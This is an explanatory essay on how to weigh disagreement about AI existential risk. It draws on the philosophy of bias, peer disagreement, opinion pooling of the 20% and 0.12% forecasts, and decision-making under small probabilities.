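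Several philosophers question whether people who look biased are reasoning badly. In *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, Kelly discusses two people who disagree about whether the death penalty deters murder and who may each become more confident after reading the same mixed evidence. Each looks harder at the evidence against their own view and so finds more flaws in it. Kelly thinks this can be reasonable, because the flaws may be real. He contrasts it with simply dismissing evidence against one's beliefs, which *Virtuous and Vicious Selective Scrutiny* (2021), a paper about his view, calls Kripkean dogmatism.

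Still, the two readers have not treated the studies equally. Suppose one of them finds three flaws in the unwelcome study after an hour and none in the welcome study after five minutes. The three flaws count, but the reader has little reason to think the welcome study has fewer. Someone who knows they read this way should allow for the difference in scrutiny.

The philosopher Kevin Dorst goes further in defending such readers. "It makes sense to scrutinize surprising information more than unsurprising information," he says in MIT's *How do reasonable people disagree?* His theory (Dorst 2023) relies on the idea that finding something gives clearer evidence than failing to find it, which he illustrates with word puzzles. Someone who sees that P_A_ET can be "planet" knows the puzzle has a solution, but someone who sees nothing can't tell whether there is no solution or they have missed it. Likewise,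 finding a flaw in an argument gives clear evidence, while finding none leaves the reader unsure. People who look for flaws in different places can therefore come to disagree in predictable ways, although each responds sensibly at every step.

Other philosophers emphasize whom people trust. Neil Levy argues in *Bad Beliefs* (2021) that people who end up with false beliefs about science have often responded reasonably to bad sources. *From belief polarization to echo chambers* argues that even seeking out an echo chamber need not be irrational, because it might be a person's best protection in a world full of organized deception.

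On this view, Henry may be an ordinary person who is unmoved by insiders' warnings because he learned from commentators he had good reason to trust that AI companies exaggerate. His doubt doesn't require a hidden motive. This defends Henry, but it doesn't make his doubt more useful to anyone else. If his sources would have called the warnings hype whether or not they were, his disbelief is weak evidence that AI is safe. Whether he is biased or has relied on poor sources therefore matters much more for deciding whether to blame him than for deciding whether to share his doubt.

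Kelly's later book, *Bias* (2022), also complicates Ballantyne's advice. He treats bias as a systematic departure from some standard, such as a bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high. He argues that people with a controversial view are sometimes rationally required to think that those who disagree are biased, even if they know nothing about how the others reached their opinion. Someone who is sure that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 25% must think that a group whose estimates cluster around 0.1% is systematically too low, and the group must think that person's estimate is too high. Both sides are being consistent, but they haven't discovered anything that could persuade a third person.

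### Fear on one side, money and status on the other

PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems, has a psychological explanation for why people don't believe its warnings. Its page *The difficult psychology of existential risk* says most people first react with ridicule, denial and disbelief, because accepting the danger would be frightening and would conflict with beliefs such as "I will probably grow old, and so will my children". PauseAI asks readers to be patient with such people and says they are not stupid.

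Some of its evidence comes from disasters, in which it reports that about 80% of people show signs of "normalcy bias", a tendency to expect life to go on as usual. Survivors of the September 11 attacks waited six minutes on average before leaving the towers, and around a thousand people shut down their computers first. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, managers overruled an engineer who had warned that its seals might fail. These cases show that people can be slow to accept a real danger, but they are all disasters that happened. A fair test would include the alarms that people rightly ignored, because expecting life to go on as usual is correct most of the time.

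Most people in YouGov's survey on the causes of extinction thought it at least somewhat likely that nuclear weapons could end humanity, which they should have denied if people deny whatever frightens them. Fear probably leads some people to deny the danger from AI, but anyone who calls it the usual reason for doubt has to explain why it doesn't have the same effect on beliefs about nuclear weapons.

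PauseAI has better evidence about people who build AI. It quotes an interview with Yoshua Bengio, who worked on neural networks for decades before he began to warn about them. He said it is very hard for someone's ego to accept that their life's work might be dangerous. "I think that I didn't want to think too much about it," he said. This is one man's memory of his own motives, which people often get wrong, and he is describing pride in his work, not fear of death. But he had little to gain from admitting it, and engineers like Iris have the same motive.

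If fear or pride makes someone deny the danger, it would probably do so whether or not the danger was real, since a false warning of extinction can be just as frightening as a true one. That person's disbelief would then be evidence of neither safety nor danger. PauseAI goes wrong here by using the method C. S. Lewis called Bulverism. It says that the correct explanation of the warnings is that AI really is dangerous, and then explains why people prefer more comforting explanations.

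It also lists two arguments as psychological obstacles. One is that every previous prediction of the end of the world has been wrong, and the other is that technology has mostly been good for people. A skeptic may find these arguments comforting, but they still need an answer. People worried about AI can reply to the first that nobody would be alive to record a correct prediction of extinction, so the record of failed predictions proves less than it seems to. That record is still a reason to ask what makes this prediction better than the others.

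Skeptics in turn accuse the concerned of wanting money, attention or power. Companies about to sell shares have an obvious financial motive, but the evidence that it explains the warnings is mixed. PauseAI answers that many of the scientists who warn about AI have nothing to gain, and that AI companies were almost completely silent about the risks until May 2023. The second claim is too strong, since fear of AI was part of the case for founding OpenAI in 2015. And a scientist with no money at stake may still enjoy the attention, or want the respect of friends who share the fear. PauseAI also argues that the concerned are not a cult because they have no single leader, rituals or dogma, but a group without these can still make its members reluctant to disagree.

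People who take jobs at AI safety charities are usually worried about AI already, so the salary can't have caused their worry, though it may sustain it. After ten years, giving up the belief could mean losing their income, their friends and the feeling of having spent the time well. A campaigner in that position might go on warning people even if the evidence turned against the danger, so their latest warning adds little evidence. The reasons that first convinced them, before they had anything to lose, are better evidence.

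Most of each side's case remains even if fear or money motivates the people making it. Skeptics still have the argument that engineers can correct problems as they appear, and Marcus's complaint that nobody has explained how everyone would die. The concerned still have the argument from instrumental convergence, and METR's evidence that AI is improving faster. Suspect motives weaken the estimates more. A listener who suspects that everyone giving a figure has a stake in it should give less weight to both sides' figures and more to whatever arguments the listener can follow.

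Psychological explanations are still useful after someone has changed their mind for other reasons. Bengio first became convinced that AI was dangerous and then asked why it had taken him so long, which is the order Lewis recommended. Someone who thinks Bengio was right the first time would say there was no mistake to explain.

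## How far to change one's mind when informed people disagree

The disagreement about AI remains even after one discounts people with suspect motives. At the end of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 debate, the median estimate of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was still 20% among the concerned and 0.12% among the skeptics. Philosophers ask what people should do in this position, when they have heard the other side's arguments and are still unpersuaded, but know that intelligent people with the same evidence reached a different answer. The question is hardest when the other person is an epistemic peer, someone as well informed as oneself and as likely to judge the question correctly.

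### Two answers to a restaurant bill

Most of the debate starts from an example in Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007). Five people agree to add a 20% tip to their dinner bill and split it evenly. One works out in his head that each person owes $43, and his friend, also in her head, gets $45. The two have done this many times, each has been right in about half of their disagreements, and neither is tired or drunk tonight. Christensen thinks each should consider the two answers about equally likely to be right.

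Conciliationists think people should move toward the view of a peer who disagrees. Besides Christensen, they include the philosophers Adam Elga and Richard Feldman. Feldman wrote that when two people's positions really are symmetrical, "suspension of judgement is called for". On the strictest version, the equal weight view, a peer's opinion counts exactly as much as one's own.

Elga has an argument for it. Suppose the man at the restaurant were entitled to be 70% sure he was right whenever he and his friend disagreed. After a hundred disagreements, he could conclude that he had been right about 70 times and was therefore better at arithmetic, without checking any of the bills on a calculator. Elga thinks this would be absurd even if the man really were better.

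The man might still reason that each share is $43 and his friend said $45, so she must have made the mistake. In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, Christensen rules this out with a principle he calls Independence, under which I should assess another person's opinion "in a way that doesn't rely on the reasoning behind my initial belief". Without this principle, a layperson could dismiss any number of experts for reaching what he thinks is the wrong answer. A skeptic breaks the rule by deciding that Evan Hubinger must be a poor judge of AI because he thinks it might kill everyone, and a concerned person breaks it by deciding that Yann LeCun can't have understood the arguments because he rejects them. The rule still allows either of them to cite a person's track record, tiredness or known bias.

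Some answers are still too strange to take seriously. If the friend says that each share is $450, more than the whole bill, the man can ignore her. Christensen argues that the man's confidence alone doesn't justify this. Christensen imagines a lottery with a million tickets, in which people have to add up three numbers on a ticket to see whether it has won. A man adds up the numbers on his friend's ticket and finds that it lost, but she adds them up and finds that it won. He was almost certain that it had lost, but he should now be much less certain. The man with the bill can ignore the $450 answer because he has used a check much more reliable than mental arithmetic (a share can't exceed the total), and his friend apparently hasn't.

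Many skeptics treat extinction by AI as a $450 answer. Goedecke, for example, finds it too silly to believe. But the comparison works only if worried people skipped the plausibility check that skeptics made, and most of them know how implausible their conclusion sounds. Yoshua Bengio resisted it for years. The long record of failed predictions of doom is a better argument for skeptics, because it is evidence of how reliable such predictions are, whatever one thinks of AI.

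### When one side has judged the evidence correctly

Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that the equal weight view gives too little weight to the evidence itself. Suppose the evidence supports a 20% probability for some claim. If one person correctly says 20% and a peer says 80%, then on the equal weight view both should move to 50%. Kelly finds it implausible that they should move equally far when one of them was right. If the two instead say 70% and 90%, both move to 80%, which seems reasonable on this view although the evidence still supports only 20%. Kelly thinks two overconfident people shouldn't be able to make their opinions reasonable just by learning what the other thinks.

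Kelly still thinks people should take their peers' opinions into account. He imagines a mathematician who proves a famous conjecture and shows the proof to several colleagues separately. Each says it is flawed. The proof is sound, but she should become less certain of it, because their judgments are evidence that she has made a mistake. On Kelly's total evidence view, how confident someone should be depends on both the original evidence and what other people made of it, and no fixed rule determines which matters more. A real proof is very strong evidence, but if enough people independently reject it, their opinions can outweigh it.

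Christensen replies that conciliationism only describes how to respond to one piece of evidence, the disagreement. The two people who met at 80% responded properly to each other, but they are still unreasonable because they misjudged the rest of the evidence. This answers the case of the two overconfident people, but Christensen and Kelly still disagree about the person who was right at the start. Christensen would move that person to about 50%, while Kelly would leave them closer to 20%.

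Kelly's view is hard to apply to the disagreement about AI because each side thinks it judged the evidence correctly. For a listener who can't assess the technical arguments, the choice between Kelly and Christensen makes little difference, because Kelly agrees that when people have little evidence of their own, other people's opinions should largely determine what they believe.

Someone could also hold firm by saying that the evidence allows more than one reasonable answer. Kelly thinks a person at 70% and a person slightly below that might both be reasonable, and might both know it. Christensen doubts that this position is stable. He imagines two doctors considering two possible diagnoses for the same patient. One gives the first diagnosis 65% and the second 35%, and her colleague reverses the figures. The treatment she favors is excruciating. She could hardly order it just because the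 opinion behind it is hers, while admitting that her colleague's opinion is equally well supported. Kelly's example also involves only a slight difference, whereas 20% is more than 160 times 0.12%.

Conciliationism has a problem of its own because many informed philosophers reject it. Weatherson (2013) points out in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* that anyone who accepts the equal weight view should therefore become less confident in it. Christensen told the interview site 3:16am that he suspected he was "a bit more confident in Conciliationism than Conciliationism says I should be."

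### Who is a peer on AI danger

If everyone had to move halfway toward every intelligent opponent, hardly anyone could keep a firm opinion on politics or ethics. Elga denies that his view requires this, because people often don't consider their opponents on such subjects peers, meaning equally likely to be right. He describes two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion. They also disagree about whether people have souls, when doctors may withhold treatment from dying infants, and how much rights matter in ethics. Even if Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she expects Beth to get the question wrong, because she thinks Beth is wrong about most of the questions connected to it. So she can consider Beth clever and well informed without treating her as a peer on abortion.

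The dispute about AI partly fits this pattern, because the institute's two groups also disagreed about how fast the world changes and how much to trust long theoretical arguments. Each side therefore has reasons beyond AI to expect the other to misjudge the risk.

Elga rejects the objection that Ann should treat the whole cluster of questions as one big disagreement and give Beth's side equal weight. If Ann set aside so much of her outlook, he argues, there would be no fact about how reliable she thought Beth was. But he also says that people who disagree about only a few connected questions should change their views a good deal. The people in the AI debate seem closer to this case than Ann and Beth are, because they mostly agreed about what AI would be able to do by 2100 and each side understood the other's arguments. If they had enough in common to judge each other's reliability, on Elga's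 view most of them probably changed their views too little.

A listener who has no settled view of AI can't use Elga's way out, because she has no related opinions of her own to check the experts against. She has to judge them from outside, and the best experts to consult may differ from one step of the argument to the next. Machine-learning researchers know most about how current systems work, so their opinions should count for a lot on whether powerful AI is coming soon. Safety researchers have spent the most time on whether it would escape control, though many chose the field because they were already worried. Superforecasters are practiced at turning mixed evidence into probabilities, mainly over short periods. None of these groups specializes in whether a hostile AI could kill most people, which also depends on biology, warfare and how power grids fail.

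If a skeptical brother-in-law has read about as much as the listener and thinks as carefully, he may well be her peer. His disagreement should then shift her view somewhat, as the friend's answer of $45 should shift the view of the man at the restaurant. But if he is only repeating what LeCun said on a podcast, she should weigh LeCun's opinion instead, and she may already have counted it.

Past predictions can help set the weight given to each person's opinion. Elkin and Pettigrew's *Opinion Pooling* describes two equally expert people at a horse race, Daniel and Fang. Daniel thought that a horse called Sugar had very probably won yesterday, and Fang thought it very unlikely. When they learn that she did win, it seems natural to trust Daniel more about today's race. A theorem by Howard Raiffa gives the adjustment, which multiplies each person's weight by the probability they gave to what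 happened, then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

In the 2022 tournament, AI experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters gave it 2.3%. If both groups start with equal weight, AI's success raises the experts' weight to 8.6/(8.6 + 2.3), or 79%. But relying on this result alone would be selective, because the Forecasting Research Institute found the two groups about equally accurate overall. The 79% also applies only to questions about how fast AI improves.

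### Why counting heads misleads

Suppose ten experts judge whether AI is an imminent danger, and each is right 60% of the time. Seven say no and three say yes. If they decided independently, each "no" multiplies the odds that AI is not an imminent danger by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each "yes" divides them by 1.5. The three yeses cancel three of the noes, so a listener who starts at even odds ends at 1.5^4, or about 5 to 1, which is an 84% chance.

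If all seven who said no had adopted the opinion of one admired colleague, their answers would count as only one. The odds of safety would then be 1.5/1.5^3, or about 0.44 to 1, which is a 31% chance. If instead the three who said yes had copied one person, the same seven-to-three vote would give a 92% chance of safety.

This is why it matters that Kelly's mathematician consults her colleagues separately. But people who copy a view can still add some evidence for it if they test it first, as when an engineer adopts a colleague's view after a month of testing in which she might have found a mistake.

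Opinions about AI are far from independent. Both groups in the institute's debate expected to learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds. If several people follow the same few researchers, their median opinion contains less information than the same number of independent judgments would. The same is true of skeptics who rely on the same few commentators.

### Combining 20% and 0.12%

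A listener who trusts both groups equally might combine their estimates into a single figure. The plain average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%. Another common method is to take the geometric mean of the odds. A probability of 20% is odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, and 0.12% is odds of about 0.0012. The square root of their product is odds of about 0.0173, or a probability of 1.7%.

The two rules respond very differently when one group changes its estimate:

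| Estimates | Plain average | Geometric mean of the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 0.12% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| 20% and 0.0012% | 10.0% | 0.17% |
| 40% and 0.12% | 20.1% | 2.8% |

The average depends almost entirely on the concerned group's estimate, so it hardly changes if the skeptics lower theirs a hundredfold. The geometric mean, however, falls to a tenth of what it was.

A forum post, *Average probabilities, not log odds*, defends the plain average for cases in which one expert is right and nobody knows which. If the true figure is equally likely to be 20% or 0.12%, the overall chance is 10%. A listener who trusts one group more can give its figure more weight. Someone who gave the concerned only an 8% chance of being right would get 1.7%, the same as the geometric mean. Using the geometric mean here therefore has the same effect as trusting the skeptics by more than eleven to one.

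The post also argues that averaging odds can produce probabilities that don't fit together. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25% each. The geometric mean of the odds gives each event 32.5%, so the probabilities add up to 97.5% instead of 100%. Rescaling fixes the total, but Elkin and Pettigrew note that the answer can then depend on how finely people divide up the outcomes.

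The geometric mean usually does better than the plain average when researchers can check the answers. Satopää and colleagues (2014) combined forecasts from about 1,300 people on 69 questions about world affairs and found the geometric mean more accurate. Commenters on the post reported the same for Metaculus, a forecasting website. One commenter also simulated experts who learn about an event at different times. In the simulation, the experts with the most extreme estimates tended to be the best informed, so a rule that responded more to extreme estimates did better. These results may not carry over to AI catastrophe, because a long-range estimate of 0.12% may reflect strong evidence or just a habit of giving low numbers.

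Two examples from the comments show why the numbers alone can't determine the rule. In the first, nine people say the chance of winning a lottery is one in 100 million, and a tenth says one in ten. The plain average is about 1%, which makes a cheap ticket look like a bargain. In the second, nine people estimate from general considerations that someone is very unlikely to catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence. The tenth looks the sequence up, finds that it belongs to the virus that causes COVID-19, and says one in ten. Skeptics tend to see the concerned as the person who is confused about the lottery, while the concerned tend to see themselves as the person who looked up the sequence.

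Sometimes the right answer lies outside the range of the estimates. Christensen thinks that if he is 92% confident of something and a friend who worked it out separately is 91% confident, he should become more than 92% confident, because the friend has confirmed his reasoning. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016) call this effect synergy. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) argues that laypeople can sometimes resolve expert disagreements with a related rule, which in effect adds one expert's evidence to another's. In its simplest form, the rule multiplies the odds, which would turn 20% and 0.12% into 0.03%. Multiplying the odds would be a mistake here, because the two groups had spent eight weeks sharing evidence and the calculation would count most of it twice.

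Elkin and Pettigrew conclude that no pooling rule suits every purpose. A listener who is deciding what to do and seriously thinks either group might be right has good reason to use the plain average, because expected harm is proportional to probability. Neither result amounts to an imminent danger on its own. Spread evenly over the 77 years to 2100, 10% comes to about 0.4% in any three years, and 1.7% to less than 0.1%. These opinions also date from 2023, and AI has since improved faster than either group in the earlier tournament expected.

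The choice of rule matters less for whether AI will kill more than 60% of humanity. The medians were 32% and 1%, so the plain average is 16.5%, and taking the geometric mean of the odds gives about 6.5%.

### Acting on a small probability

People who disagree this much about the danger can still agree about what to do. One of the institute's skeptics considered themselves "risk concerned", and another called the risk "low at a glance but far too high considering the stakes". A third wanted the same policy response whether the risk was 1% or 25%.

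A bad enough outcome deserves attention even if it is unlikely. If the catastrophe killed all eight billion people alive today, the skeptics' estimate of a 0.12% chance would mean 9.6 million expected deaths, and the concerned group's estimate of 20% would mean 1.6 billion. If making companies pass independent safety tests lowered the risk by one hundredth, it would save 96,000 expected lives by the skeptics' estimate and 16 million by the concerned group's. If the tests cost little, both groups should support them.

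The two groups would disagree about measures with large downsides. Suppose a ban on advanced AI halved the risk but caused 20 million deaths by delaying new medicines. The ban would save an expected 4.8 million lives by the skeptics' estimate, and so do more harm than good, but 800 million by the concerned group's estimate. So the skeptic who wanted the same response at 1% and at 25% is right about precautions with small downsides but not about every policy.

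The same arithmetic can seem to justify any demand if a large enough harm or reward always makes up for a small probability. In Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), a mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet in exchange for a huge reward the next day. Pascal is nearly certain that the man is lying, but the mugger keeps raising the reward until it makes up for the small chance that he is telling the truth.

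Ignoring every probability below some cutoff, such as one in a million, would justify refusing the mugger. But then a company could take 20,000 separate risks of one in two million each and ignore them all, although together they add up to about 1%. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2024) argues that every theory must do at least one of three unwelcome things: accept reckless gambles, refuse enormous gains to avoid tiny extra risks, or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

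The objection is weak if the skeptics' own figure of 0.12% is right. That is about one in 830, and engineers who design aircraft and nuclear plants guard against much less likely disasters. The objection is stronger if the figure can't be trusted. In the study that AI Impacts cites, one way of asking the question produced estimates nearly a million times lower than another. If the chance is one in 20 million, the expected number of deaths among people now alive is 400, and the case for making AI a top priority has to rest mainly on future generations. Someone concerned only about their own family's safety could reasonably ignore a risk that small.

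A 0.12% risk over the rest of the century may give a parent little reason to move house, change jobs or lose sleep. But a law protects billions of people at once, so it is consistent for the same parent to vote for safety tests and rarely think about AI at home.

### Whether the stakes change what one may believe

Some philosophers think the stakes also affect belief. In Jason Stanley's *Knowledge and Practical Interests* (2005), Hannah drives to the bank on a Friday afternoon to deposit her pay and finds a long line. She remembers that the bank was open on a Saturday two weeks ago, though banks sometimes change their hours. If nothing depends on the deposit, she seems to know that the bank will be open tomorrow. But if she will miss an important payment unless the money arrives by Saturday, she seems not to know, although her evidence is the same. Philosophers call this idea pragmatic encroachment.

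In *Evidence, Pragmatics, and Justification* (2002), Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath argue, roughly, that someone is justified in believing a claim only if it is rational for them to act as if it were true. Suppose Julia gives AI a 1% chance of killing her family. On an ordinary view, she plausibly believes they are safe. On Fantl and McGrath's view, she may not be justified in believing this if a cheap precaution is available, because acting as if they were safe would mean refusing it.

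Critics think this gives practical matters too much influence over knowledge. If it were right, a hermit with nobody to lose might know that AI was safe, while a mother with the same evidence did not. They would say that Hannah may well know the bank will be open, but should still wait in line because a mistake would have serious consequences. Julia could likewise believe her family is safe and support the precaution anyway.

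On either view, Julia should take the precaution, but the stakes don't make the catastrophe more probable. If she raised her estimate from 1% to 10% because extinction would be so terrible, and then multiplied it by the harm, she would be counting the harm twice. Pragmatic encroachment would also apply to someone who is convinced that AI will kill everyone. If a ban might cause millions of deaths by delaying medicines, that person can't treat the danger as settled either.
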